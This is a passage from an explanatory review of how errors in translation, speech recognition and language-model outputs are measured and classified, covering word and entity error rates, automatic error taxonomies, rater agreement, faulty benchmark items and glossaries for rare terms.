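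The proposed remedy, LQM, sorts errors by six levels of language. Sociolinguistic errors involve the wrong dialect or the wrong level of formality. Pragmatic errors involve what the speaker was trying to do, and semantic errors involve what the words mean. The other three levels cover grammar, spelling conventions and garbled characters. When the researchers sorted the same 6,113 errors this way, the most common type was slipping into standard Arabic (14.8%), followed by errors in names (9.4%) and the use of the wrong dialect (8.8%).

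The new classes also showed a difference between translation directions that the label "mistranslation" had hidden. In translations into English, between 68% and 92% of the errors were semantic, depending on the dialect. In translations from English, between 40% and 82% were sociolinguistic. The two directions need different reviewers. Someone who speaks Moroccan Arabic can see that a text is in the wrong dialect without reading the English original, but finding a fluent English sentence with the wrong meaning requires someone who understands the dialect to compare it with the source.

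But finer classes are harder to apply consistently. When annotators marked overlapping words, their agreement was 0.48 out of 1 on the exact type of error and 0.66 on the broad category. The results show that LQM separates errors that MQM groups together, but not yet whether developers fix more errors with it or reviewers catch more, which remains to be tested.

### Word error rate

Speech recognition has a much simpler standard measure. A program lines up the system's transcript with a correct one, called the reference, using as few edits as possible. It then counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

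word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

If the reference has 100 words and the system gets three wrong, leaves out two and adds one, the word error rate is 6%. A system that adds a lot of words can score above 100%.

Word error rate counts every edit the same. Suppose a doctor dictates a 100-word note that includes "continue the hydralazine", a drug for high blood pressure. The word error rate is 1% whether the system writes "continue a hydralazine" or "continue the hydroxyzine", which is an antihistamine. The formula has no equivalent of MQM's severity step, because the program only checks whether words differ, not what a reader would do with them.

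Important words also tend to be a small part of any text, so errors on them barely affect the total error rate. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven dictation systems on 106 English messages that one person read aloud. Names made up 183 of the 10,776 words, or 1.7%. Deepgram had the largest gap in accuracy between names and other words, getting 81.4% of the words in names right and 91.1% of the rest. That 9.7-point gap amounts to about 18 extra wrong words, which add about 0.2 points to the word error rate. Deepgram's total on messages recorded in a quiet room was 13.6%, so closing the gap would hardly be noticeable in that figure.

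The gap is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 16.7 points. Mansoor and colleagues ran Deepgram without its option for adding custom vocabulary. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, they found no other system with a gap clearly above zero. But whatever the exact gap, name errors have little effect on the overall word error rate, since even getting every name wrong would add less than two points to it.

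An overall error rate can also hide a trade-off between classes of error. Deng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers*, gave a speech model a list of 100 words to pay extra attention to while transcribing audiobooks. Its error rate fell from 10.4% to 8.8% on the listed words and rose from 1.4% to 1.6% on all other words. The overall word error rate barely changed, from 2.41% to 2.42%. A pharmacy that had put its drug names on the list would probably consider this a good trade-off, but couldn't detect it from the overall rate.

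### Entity error rate

One solution is to measure errors in the important words separately. Deng and colleagues use the entity error rate, the fraction of entities in the reference transcript, such as personal names and medical terms, that the system doesn't get completely right. One wrong word in a three-word product name makes the whole name an error. They compared a standard speech model with one that writes a short analysis of the topic before it transcribes. On pharmacy recordings, the analysis lowered the entity error rate from 9.0% to 6.0%. When the model instead received context that another AI model had prepared to stand in for a user's notes, the rate fell to 3.1%. With its own analysis, the model got 3.5% of entities wrong in patient histories but 14.5% in recordings about gaming.

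Two systems with nearly the same word error rate can differ widely in the share of entities they miss. *Beyond WER* (Husain, Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested systems on conversational English from learners in India, Indonesia and Latin America. On the Latin American recordings, the speech model Whisper and an unadapted version of Qwen had word error rates of 16.4% and 16.8%, but Whisper missed 23% of the entities and Qwen missed 31%.

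The entity error rate also misses some errors, because it checks only the entities in the reference. It counts names that the system missed or garbled but not names that it made up. The invented patient name "Gemzar" would not have raised a medical scribe's entity error rate. Someone also has to identify the entities, which isn't always easy. Mansoor and colleagues found that only 156 of 327 words capitalized mid-sentence were names, so they had to write a more detailed rule.

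### Sorting speech errors by kind

Mansoor and colleagues used a program with fixed rules to sort every error into four levels. Recognition errors are words that the system replaced with others, left out or added. Formatting errors are words that it recognized correctly but wrote in the wrong form, such as "seven" for "7". Language errors occur when someone switches languages and the system drops or translates one of them. The last level covers audio that the surrounding app never passed to the model.

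The levels help explain what makes up a word error rate. OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe and Zoom Scribe had almost the same rate on quiet English, 7.3% and 7.4%. On whispered messages, GPT-Live's rose to 8.8% and Zoom's to 34.7%, nearly all of it missing words. At least 16% of GPT-Live's English errors were numbers written in a different form from the script, which most readers would not mind. The word error rate can therefore make a system look worse for harmless differences, while mistakes on names barely affect it.

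Missing words are especially hard for a reviewer to notice. Two systems from AssemblyAI cut off at least the last three words of four out of 16 whispered messages, leaving no visible gap. A person who reads only the transcript may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Knowing the level can also show who should fix the problem. Qwen left out 32% of whispered words, but most of the loss came from a speech detector that the researchers themselves had put in front of the model. When they made the detector less strict, the share fell to 6%. They could check this only for the two models they ran themselves, because with a commercial service they could see that words were missing but not which part had dropped them.

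Even with a fixed rule, someone has to decide what the right answer is. The person reading the messages sometimes repeated words or corrected a slip, so Mansoor and colleagues made two reference transcripts, one of what the speaker meant to write and one of what the speaker said. On quiet English, Google's Gemini had a word error rate of 6.9% against the intended text and 3.7% against the spoken words. The intended text is the sensible reference for an email. Husain and colleagues wanted a record of the spoken words, including every "um", because their language learners use it to judge their own fluency.

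Husain and colleagues sort errors into six classes: similar-sounding words (such as "the break" for "tea break"), misspelled or garbled names, gibberish, invented content, missing content, and audio too poor for anyone to transcribe. They put any utterance with a name error in the name class, even if it contains other errors. This rule settles in advance the ordering problem that Karpathy and colleagues had with their oracles, but it also makes name errors look as common as possible compared with the other classes.

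An AI model assigns the classes by comparing each transcript with a reference. Husain and colleagues tried 18 models and chose the one that agreed most often with human labels, on 83.8% of 210 samples. It did better on names than on similar-sounding words. Because they chose it using those same 210 samples, its agreement on new ones is probably a little lower. The references in the main test also came from an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers preferred it to professional annotators, who had misspelled local foods and bands they didn't know, and a person checked 750 of its transcripts. Most of the "errors" are therefore differences between one model's transcript and another's, which a third model can classify. Husain and colleagues use the classes for diagnosis and publish no counts for them, so their study lists what to look for in accented speech but doesn't estimate which kinds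 of error are most common.

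## Automatic error taxonomies for language models and their reliability

The researchers who sorted speech errors in accented English wrote the list of classes themselves and had a model apply it. Large language models do so many different tasks that any list written in advance would probably miss many kinds of error. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore have a model write the classes as well. They call the method ErrorMap and the taxonomy they built with it ErrorAtlas.

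### How ErrorMap builds its classes

In the first stage, an analyst model diagnoses each wrong answer using the reference answer, if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each item and quotes its evidence. Then it picks the first major error, on the theory that later mistakes usually follow from it, and gives that error a short title in its own words. For example, when asked what the drug Tasmar contains, a model named the active ingredient and described what the drug treats, but left out the inactive ingredients. The analyst called this error "Omission of Required Ingredient List".

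The second stage groups the titles. A model reads a batch of them and proposes categories, revises the categories as it reads more batches, and then checks them for overlap. It then puts every title into exactly one category. The same procedure can be repeated within each category and subcategory until further splits are no longer meaningful.

For ErrorAtlas, the analyst (OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b) diagnosed about 7,000 failures, roughly a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset. These were the five most common of the 17 classes:

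| Class | Share of errors | Models affected (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 82 |
| Specification misinterpretation | 11.5% | 70 |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 56 |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 56 |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 54 |

The two largest classes are both failures to do what the question asked. But weaker models contribute more failures to the pool, and some of the models are as old as GPT-4o, so a current model's errors may be distributed quite differently.

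### Sorting by topic and by cause

Sorting failures by the topic of the question is simpler but doesn't explain much, because a model can fail on a differential equation by misreading the question, making an arithmetic mistake or applying the wrong rule. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues looked at three test sets that are meant to be hard because of the reasoning they require. About 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning, such as miscalculations, miscounts and missing elements.

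An overseer still needs the topic, because it is known in advance and the cause of an error is not, but can use the two together. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues split the errors on one test set by subject, factual errors were unusually common in health questions, even more so than in history. If the same were true of a deployed system, its operator could pick out health answers and tell reviewers to check the facts first.

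### How far the validation goes

Most of the validation of ErrorAtlas relied on a second model. Given an error and two classes, the assigned one and another chosen at random, this model picked the assigned class 92% of the time. This is an easy test because a random alternative is seldom plausible. An arithmetic slip, for example, is easy to tell from an unjustified refusal to answer. It is harder to choose between similar classes, such as "logical reasoning error" and "incomplete reasoning". The second model also accepted 89% of the diagnoses, but approving a diagnosis is easier than reaching the same one independently.

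In a harder test, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues repeated the diagnoses with reworded prompts and compared 100 pairs of titles by hand. In 25 of the pairs, the two titles named different errors. The list of classes was more stable. Rebuilding it with a reworded prompt and a larger sample recovered 88% of the original classes, though a smaller model with half the original sample recovered only 52%. But two runs can produce the same list of classes and still assign many individual errors to different classes.

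The instructions also allow only one class per error, although Ashury-Tahan and colleagues admit that one mistake may reflect several problems. For example, if a model writes that messenger RNA carries amino acids to the ribosome (transfer RNA does that), it may have a fact wrong or may have confused the roles of two molecules.

### Predicting the failures of a new model

If error classes capture something general about language models, a taxonomy built from some models should help predict where another one fails. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) tested this with 18 models and 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks. Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model had failed and grouped them mainly by which models failed them, and only slightly by wording. A model then named each of the 25 resulting groups.

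Saban left out each model in turn, rebuilt the groups from the other 17, and used a small sample of the left-out model's results to estimate which groups it was weakest on. Kendall's tau measures how well the estimated ranking matches the true one. It is 1 when the two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Tasks sampled | Sampling spread over the groups | Random sampling | Best other method |
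|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The taxonomy is useful to someone who can run only about 50 test tasks. With 500, random sampling does almost as well, and a method that picks the tasks with the most uncertain results gets the ranking exactly right. At 50 tasks, the taxonomy's advantage over random sampling looks reliable, but its advantage over the best other method is within the margin of error. The comparison also somewhat favours the taxonomy, because the methods are judged on how well they recover a ranking of the taxonomy's own groups.

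Saban also predicted the weak groups without running the left-out model, by assuming it would fail where the most similar known model failed. This gave an AUC of 0.88, meaning that for one group the model mostly fails and one it mostly passes, there is an 88% chance that the prediction ranks the failed one as weaker. A majority vote of the known models scored 0.74. However, the left-out models were no more capable than the rest, and Saban does not claim that a taxonomy built from weaker models would carry over to much stronger ones, as an overseer would need it to after a major upgrade.

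The names of the error groups are less reliable than the groupings themselves. When a second model renamed an earlier version of the groups, its names differed from the originals mainly on whether a group showed a failure of reasoning or a gap in knowledge. A reviewer would want to know which, to decide whether to check an argument or look up a fact.

### When one failure fits several classes

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, shows how much the size of a class can depend on the sorting procedure. The study began as an ordinary comparison of models. Twelve models solved school-level word problems in eleven languages, and 1,546 of the 2,316 usable answers were wrong. One of the twelve, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, then served as the inspector for all of them. It looked separately for three kinds of failure and quoted evidence for any it found:

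- Compositional collapse: the model mentions a required part of the problem and later drops or misuses it.
- Reasoning drift: the early steps are right, but a later step introduces an error that spreads.
- Format instability: the answer breaks a required layout.

A program used this evidence to assign each failure one class, testing for each kind in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Failures with no evidence for any kind went into a catch-all class. The program tested for collapse first, and collapse was the most common class assigned in every model.

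But 50.1% of the failures had evidence for more than one class, nearly always collapse and drift. These two can easily overlap. A model that notes a discount in step one and forgets it in step four has both dropped a required part and gone wrong after starting well. When Beesetty made the program test for drift first, drift became the most common class in eleven of the twelve models. Across the six possible orders, collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. The oracles of 2015 had the same order problem, but here the main result depends on the order.

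Overlap was less common in better models. It occurred in 38.7% of failures among the eight models that got at least a tenth of the problems right, and was lowest, at 10.9%, for Claude Sonnet 5, which was inspecting its own answers. Beesetty replaced the original result with the share of failures that showed any evidence of collapse, which doesn't depend on the order. This share ranged from 50% to 90% across models, but it still relies on the inspector recognising collapse correctly.

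### Agreement on the answer but not on the class

To check that assumption, native speakers of all eleven languages read 179 of the answers and marked each one right or wrong. For each wrong answer, they also said whether the model had identified an important detail but later lost or misapplied it. They did not see the class name or the inspector's verdict.

The speakers agreed with the inspector almost perfectly on correctness, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, but kappa was only 0.09 on collapse. Of the 142 answers that the speakers judged wrong, both the speaker and the inspector found collapse in 38, only the inspector found it in 56, only the speaker found it in 14, and neither found it in 34. They therefore agreed on 50.7% of these answers, compared with the 45.7% expected by chance. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, which here is 5.0 ÷ 54.3, or 0.09.

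People could apply the class, at least with the definition and example they were given. To check whether vagueness in the class explained the inspector's low agreement, Beesetty had a second speaker of each language rate the same 142 answers. On the 121 where the second speaker gave a definite verdict, the two speakers agreed with a kappa of 0.66, while neither reached a kappa of 0.1 with the inspector.

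Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the speakers' instructions word for word. On the answers where all of them gave a definite verdict, its kappa with the second speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64, nearly as high as the kappa between the speakers. So most of the disagreement came from the prompt, not the model. The original prompt counted details the model had invented as well as those it had noticed, told the inspector to look for every kind of failure and to judge against the reference answer, and gave no example. The experiment changed all of this at once, so it can't show which difference mattered most. The shared example may also have led everyone to read the definition in the same narrow way.

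Checking against a second model would have revealed the problem less clearly. With the original prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's kappa on the 142 answers was 0.35 with the inspector but at most 0.09 with either group of speakers. This is a reason to be wary of validation that relies mostly on a second model, as ErrorAtlas's does.

Agreement can also vary widely within one taxonomy. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports on models compressed by storing their numbers less precisely. Two people agreed on the classes with a kappa of 0.91. Two passes by model judges agreed on 81% of cases in a class called shortcut collapse, but only 8% of cases where a model kept calculating after reaching the right answer, and none where one early error silently spread. An average over all classes (71% in that study) is therefore a poor guide to agreement on any one class.

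Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares classes of failure across models:

1. Change the order of the tests. If the most common class changes, report a figure that doesn't depend on the order.
2. Report how many failures fit more than one class.
3. Have people label an independent sample, including the hard cases. Beesetty's first results came from six languages in which the models did best, and there the inspector and the speakers found collapse about equally often.
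4. If one rater finds a class much more often than another, look at the items responsible before blaming the rater.

The fourth check led Beesetty to a fault in the test itself.

### Faulty test items that look like model errors

The inspector found collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of speakers did. Much of the excess came from two problems about the share of puppies that have spots. Of the 32 answers to these problems that people reviewed, the inspector recorded collapse in 27, and the two groups of speakers recorded it in four and eight. In English, each of one owner's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. The translated text therefore supported an answer of 11%, while the reference answer was 89%. All twelve models scored zero on these problems in both languages.

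When these two problems were removed from every language, the ratio fell from 1.81 to 1.17. An overseer who had seen only the class labels might have trained Bengali reviewers to look for dropped details, even though the models had mostly answered the questions they were given.

As models improve, faulty test questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, so that a model is marked wrong on all 20 regardless of its ability. A model that fails 20% of the sound questions makes 196 real errors, and the faulty questions are 9% of its apparent errors. A model that fails 1% makes about ten real errors, and the faulty questions are two thirds of the total. An automatic taxonomy will still assign a diagnosis to most of the faulty questions.

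In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) measured what share of model errors came from faulty questions. They took samples from fifteen older benchmarks, inspected every question that at least one leading model had got wrong, and corrected or removed the faulty ones. Faulty questions had caused 48% of the models' errors on the school maths benchmark GSM8K, 93% on a set of simple equations, and none on two logic tests that a program had generated.

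Vendrow and colleagues found that some of the remaining errors were real and quite regular failures rather than noise. When a question asked which of two events happened second, three models gave the first event more than 85% of the time. The faulty questions had made such patterns hard to see.

The proportions are more extreme with current models. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 250 questions from four benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong on every attempt at these questions. In 143 cases the question or the reference answer was faulty. In another 95 the model was right and the automatic grader was wrong, often because the answer was in a different but equivalent algebraic form. Only 12 were real errors by the model. Questions that a strong model never gets right are especially likely to be faulty, so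 the 95% rate of false errors in this sample can't be generalized to all the answers marked wrong. After corrections, the model still got 21% of its attempts wrong on the hardest of the four benchmarks.

Ansari and colleagues then looked at 45 questions, from these and two other benchmarks, that the model still usually failed after the corrections. The model repeatedly answered a slightly different question from the one asked. In one case, all four attempts found the right three numbers but added up their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. Other answers overlooked a special case that the question allowed, or used a valid result where its conditions didn't hold. A reviewer might catch the wrong sum by rereading the question, but would need to know the physics to catch the other errors.

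Programming benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed. It found that 59.4% had faulty tests or descriptions. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a later audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, suggested that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. AI agents and engineers also sorted the faults into categories, but their choices overlapped in only 74% of cases, and the engineers more often chose several categories for one task.

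Scoring faults may also have affected FailureScope. In Saban's data, every leading model failed the same 356 of 500 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU. But Vendrow and colleagues put the best accuracy on MMLU above 90% by early 2025, so a fault in the scoring or set-up is a more likely cause than a lack of ability. If so, some of FailureScope's groups may predict which tasks are scored incorrectly.

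Experts can't reread every benchmark question, but statistics can help them choose which ones to check. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used a method from educational testing that estimates the properties of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Of the questions the method flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective reference answer, compared with 3% of the others.

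### What a class label needs before a review policy relies on it

How reliable a label must be depends on its use. Someone deciding how to train reviewers needs only the totals for each class, which can be roughly right even when many individual labels are wrong, because opposite mistakes can cancel out. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) uses its automatic labels to compare totals but not to interpret individual cases. Those labels matched the majority of three model raters in 77% of comparable failures.

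Deciding who should look at a particular output is more demanding. If every answer labeled "collapse" in Beesetty's sample had gone to a specialist, the specialist would have received 94 answers. The first group of speakers saw collapse in only 38 of those. They also saw it in 14 answers without the label, which the specialist would not have received.

Labels need to be reliable only where they change what a reviewer does. A reviewer would check for collapse and drift in much the same way, by working through the steps, so a policy could merge them and lose little. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) shows how much a coarser distinction can improve agreement. On 50 answers, a model judge and one of the researchers agreed on three classes of failure with a kappa of 0.63. Kappa was 0.85 on the cases in the two classes that the paper's argument depended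 on.

Before a policy relies on a class, people should check that a sample of its errors are real, which includes checking the reference answers. Two people working separately should mostly agree on which errors belong in it. The automatic labeller, using the same prompt it will use in practice, should agree with them about as well as they agree with each other. The size of the class should hold when the order of the tests changes, and the class should still describe failures of a model whose errors were not used to define it. After an upgrade, that means labelling a fresh sample. Beesetty's two rounds of human review covered 179 and 142 answers for a single class. That much review is practical for the few classes a policy depends on, but probably not for all 17 in ErrorAtlas every time a model changes.

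## Rare words, names and technical terms

An error class based on word frequency avoids much of the labelling trouble that Beesetty had, because a program can look up how often a word occurs in a large collection of text, and anyone who runs it gets the same answer. Frequency also predicts errors well. Larger models and more training data have made models much better at rare words, but they still get them wrong far more often than common ones.

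### Why frequency matters

In an MIT lecture on animal behaviour, the lecturer mentions two researchers, Seitz and Lorenz. Trinh, He and Whitehill (2025), in *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision*, ran a recording of the lecture through two speech recognizers, Whisper and Canary. Both wrote "lawrence" for Lorenz. For Seitz, Whisper wrote "zaitz" and Canary wrote "zeitz".

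A speech recognizer weighs how well each possible word fits the sound against how common that word is. If the sound fits "Lorenz" twice as well as "Lawrence", but "Lawrence" is 20 times as common in the training transcripts, then "Lawrence" comes out ten times as likely. This is reasonable for speech in general, but it can cause errors in a lecture on animal behaviour, where "Lorenz" is the more likely name. Modern recognizers don't multiply two separate numbers like this, but they learn from transcripts in which "Lawrence" is more common, so the effect is similar.

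Rare words are also harder because the model has had few examples of how they sound in different voices, so its estimate of how well the sound fits the word is also poor. Names are often hard to tell apart by sound, as with "Seitz", "Zeitz" and "Zaitz", and the grammar of the sentence doesn't rule any of them out.

In translation, the neighbours are other ways of saying the same thing. Liao and Melero (2026) point out in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* that Spanish-speaking programmers use the English term "pull request". A general-purpose system may instead write "solicitud de extracción", which is a reasonable translation of the words but not the term that programmers see on their screens.

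### Error rates by word frequency

*Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the speech recognizer OWSM missed words of varying rarity. The tests used recordings of people reading English aloud, from two datasets: LibriSpeech, which comes from audiobooks, and FLEURS, which has more names and numbers.

| Frequency in English | Missed in LibriSpeech | Missed in FLEURS |
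|---|---|---|
| Common (over about 32 per million words) | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| Medium (about 3 to 32 per million) | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Rare (about 0.3 to 3 per million) | 8.9% | 27.0% |
| Very rare (under about 0.3 per million) | 32.9% | 66.7% |

Very rare words made up less than 4% of the words in the LibriSpeech sample but about a third of the misses. That share would probably be smaller in ordinary speech, because the researchers added sentences full of rare words. The 66.7% figure comes from only 60 words. Some of the misses are harmless, since a different spelling of the same name, such as "Bessie" for "Bessy", counts as a miss.

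Two other recognizers did about equally badly on the very rare LibriSpeech words, missing 30% and 32%, but they often missed different words. For 54% of all the LibriSpeech words that OWSM missed, at least one of the other two gave the correct transcription, so the recording was clear enough in many cases. All three missed the same 21.6% of the very rare words.

### When the checker has the same weakness

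Borodin and colleagues made these measurements to test a common way of checking speech synthesis. Developers have a recognizer transcribe the synthetic speech and count every difference from the original text as a synthesis error. If the recognizer would have missed a word in human speech too, this method may wrongly attribute the recognizer's mistake to the synthesis system.

In one test sentence, OWSM transcribed the synthetic "stile" as "style", but it had also missed the word in the human recording, and the other two recognizers transcribed the synthetic version correctly. But "Phoebe" looks like a real mispronunciation, because all three recognizers got it right from the human recording and none did from the synthetic speech, which two of them usually transcribed as "fuby".

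The researchers then counted a synthesis error only if at least one recognizer got the word right from the human recording and none got it right from any synthetic version. On very rare LibriSpeech words, this lowered the apparent error rate from 10.1% to 3.4% for one synthesis system and from 13.4% to 4.7% for another. Some of the drop was inevitable, because three recognizers have more chances than one to get a word right. Across all the words tested, nearly half of the remaining errors may be spelling variants or similar artefacts, and nobody had yet listened to them.

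Excluding every word that the recognizer misses in human speech would remove the words most likely to be synthesized incorrectly. The other two recognizers found synthesis errors in 4% to 6% of those words, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% of the rest.

### Galen's drug recipes

*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rare terms predict bad translations. Three 2025 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, translated 20 paragraphs by the ancient Greek physician Galen. Ten came from *On Mixtures*, a work of medical theory with two recent English translations, and ten from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. Specialists who didn't know which model had written each translation marked the errors with an adapted version of MQM and discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

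| In 30 translations of each work | *On Mixtures* | Drug recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology errors | 74 (43.5%) | 198 (74.7%) |
| Other accuracy errors | 96 (56.5%) | 67 (25.3%) |
| Critical errors of either kind | 5 (2.9%) | 57 (21.5%) |
| Average score out of 100 | 95.2 | 79.9 |

The percentages are shares of all errors, but the rates changed in the same direction. Terminology errors rose from 2.5 to 6.6 per translation, while other accuracy errors fell from 3.2 to 2.2.

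Zainaldin and colleagues measured rarity as the share of a passage's vocabulary that occurred fewer than 50 times in a ten-million-word collection of ancient Greek. This share was over 40% in two of the recipe passages and at most 24% in every other passage. Translations of those two passages scored 33.8 on average, compared with 91.4 for the other eight recipe passages. Across all ten, the share of rare words had a correlation of −0.97 with the score and +0.92 with the number of critical errors.

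These correlations depend heavily on the two extreme passages. Without them, the correlation with the score weakens to −0.71, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The study therefore supports flagging passages packed with rare terms, but not treating every small increase in rarity as a warning. Checking only the two extreme passages would have covered 40 of the 57 critical errors in the recipes. The other 17 were in passages with fewer rare terms, including two where all three models made critical errors.

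The models may have done better on *On Mixtures* partly because they had seen its published translations in training, but that can't explain the large differences within the recipe book, which had no English translation. It is harder to tell whether rarity itself causes the errors. Some of the rare terms are difficult for people too, and scholars still disagree about which copper compounds Galen meant by certain names. But the models also got words wrong that have a plain English equivalent, such as *elelisphakos* (sage).

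An automatic quality score would have been little help in finding the worst translation. The specialists gave it zero, but COMET, a widely used score, rated it 73.3, only three points below the average for the recipe book. Zainaldin and colleagues suggest using word frequency as an easy way to find risky passages in other specialised fields. This seems plausible, but they tested it on only one author.

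### Supplied word lists

One remedy is to give the recognizer a list of words to expect, as Deng and colleagues did. Huber and Waibel (2026) compared two ways of doing this in *How to Recognize New Words*. The first, context biasing, adds components to an existing recognizer so that it can use a list. In one version, each listed name becomes a temporary item in the recognizer's vocabulary, so the recognizer can produce the name in one step instead of assembling it from common fragments. The second puts the list in the prompt of a speech language model, which takes both text and audio as input.

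The table gives the word error rate on rare words in YouTube videos. The "exact list" contains only the rare words spoken in the clip.

| System | No list | Exact list | Exact list plus 250 other words | Only 250 other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper with context biasing | 48.1% | 5.7% | 6.7% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni, list in prompt | 51.6% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 48.9% |
| VibeVoice-ASR, list in prompt | 60.2% | 4.2% | 27.9% | 59.5% |

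Context biasing removed 88% of the errors when the list was perfect, and extra words did little harm. The speech language models did slightly better with a perfect list but much worse with a long one. They also did better on words near the start of the prompt. A perfect list is unrealistic because it requires knowing in advance exactly which rare words a clip contains. The column with 250 extra words is closer to a company's list of customers or a hospital's list of drugs.

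Long lists work better if another model first filters out the words that don't occur in the audio. This reduced VibeVoice's error rate with the long list from 27.9% to 8.7%. But the filter has to check every word against every clip, and it dropped between 1% and 6% of the listed words that speakers had said.

On recordings of companies' earnings calls, even a perfect list only cut Whisper's rare-word error rate from 18.7% to 9.8%. When the list held 250 wrong words and none of the right ones, the rate rose to 29.0%. With this method, most of the extra errors from long lists were listed words that nobody had said. A reviewer could find such errors hard to notice, because a name from the company's own customer list looks plausible.

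### Context from slides and emails

Nobody has to write a list of names if related documents already contain them. Trinh and colleagues' program searched the slides from the MIT lectures for names that sounded like names in the transcript, then gave these to a language model along with the sentences they came from. The model either corrected the transcript or left it unchanged, and it restored both "Seitz" and "Lorenz". Over 17 hours of lectures, the word error rate on names fell from 32.3% to 22.7%, while the rate on other words stayed at 7.0%.

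Without the selection step, when the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, received the full slides, the error rate on names rose to 43.4%. Choosing names by sound alone also caused errors. A program that replaced each name with a random similar-sounding one from the slides turned "Margaret Mead" into "margaret mit".

About a third of the words in names weren't in the slides. After correction, the error rate on these missing names was 23.6%, which Trinh and colleagues take as a sign that the method does them no harm. But they compare it with the 32.3% error rate for all names before correction, and the missing names may have been easier from the start.

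A workplace has more documents to draw on. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) simulated companies with synthetic meeting recordings, emails, slides and staff lists. It tested two sets of commercial models on 238 meetings, first with the audio alone and then with all the other material added, including voice samples of the speakers.

| | OpenAI: audio only | OpenAI: with context | Google: audio only | Google: with context |
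|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical terms found | 68.4% | 77.8% | 80.9% | 84.1% |
| Numbers and dates found | 68.0% | 88.3% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Word error rate | 16.2% | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.5% |

As with names in dictated messages, the word error rate hardly reflected the improvement. In one meeting, the OpenAI system assigned a task to "Bevan", a person who didn't exist. When it also had its own notes from earlier meetings, it wrote "Devin". It identified the right person, Devon Ashby, only when it had the company's documents and voice samples. The earlier notes generally helped little with technical terms, perhaps because they contained similar mistakes.

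Even with all this context, the systems missed 22% and 16% of the technical terms. They would probably miss more at real companies, since the simulated documents contained no typing errors. The improvement on numbers is hard to interpret. The paper attributes it to the documents in its main results, but says in its error analysis that number errors improved less because the documents contained few numbers.

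### Glossaries in translation

*Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (Semenov, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which systems translated sentences from software documentation into German, Russian and Spanish. Each sentence came with a glossary that gave the required translations, usually for one or two terms. The best systems used the required term more than 97% of the time, though longer documents were harder.

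The organisers also gave the systems a second glossary, made of ordinary words from the same sentence, to test whether the terms themselves helped or whether any hint about the correct translation would do. A system based on OpenAI's o3 used the required terms 99.1% of the time with the real glossary and 49.2% of the time with the ordinary words. The second figure shouldn't be taken as typical of unaided translation, because the organisers had picked sentences in which a human editor had to correct a term.

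A high score for terms doesn't guarantee a good translation. The Laniqo system scored 99.3% on terms but 61.7 on chrF++, which measures how closely a text resembles a human translation. The o3 system scored 71.0 on chrF++.

The 2026 task was more realistic. According to WMT26 (2026), systems translated documents of about 2,000 words with one glossary for the whole collection, so they had to identify which entries applied. A second track replaced the glossary with sample translations from which systems could learn the terms. Liao and Melero report that in the glossary track, the eight systems that used the required terms most often scored between 93.4% and 95.7%. The human translation scored 96.4%, but five of the eight systems beat it on the Polish texts. A good translator probably doesn't always repeat the glossary term, so the last few percentage points are weak evidence of real mistakes.

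The organisers' paper is subtitled "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them". Finding a term can fail in Liao and Melero's own system, where a program searches each part of the document for glossary terms and passes only the matching entries to the model. If the program doesn't recognise an inflected form of a term, the model never receives the entry and uses its usual translation.

Models can also fail to use a glossary entry they are given. Liao and Melero found that nearly half of their candidate training examples were useless for teaching a model to follow a glossary, because the model already produced the required terms without one. Training only on the other examples, where the glossary required a different term from the one the model usually produced, gave 89.9% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for training on the same number of easy examples.

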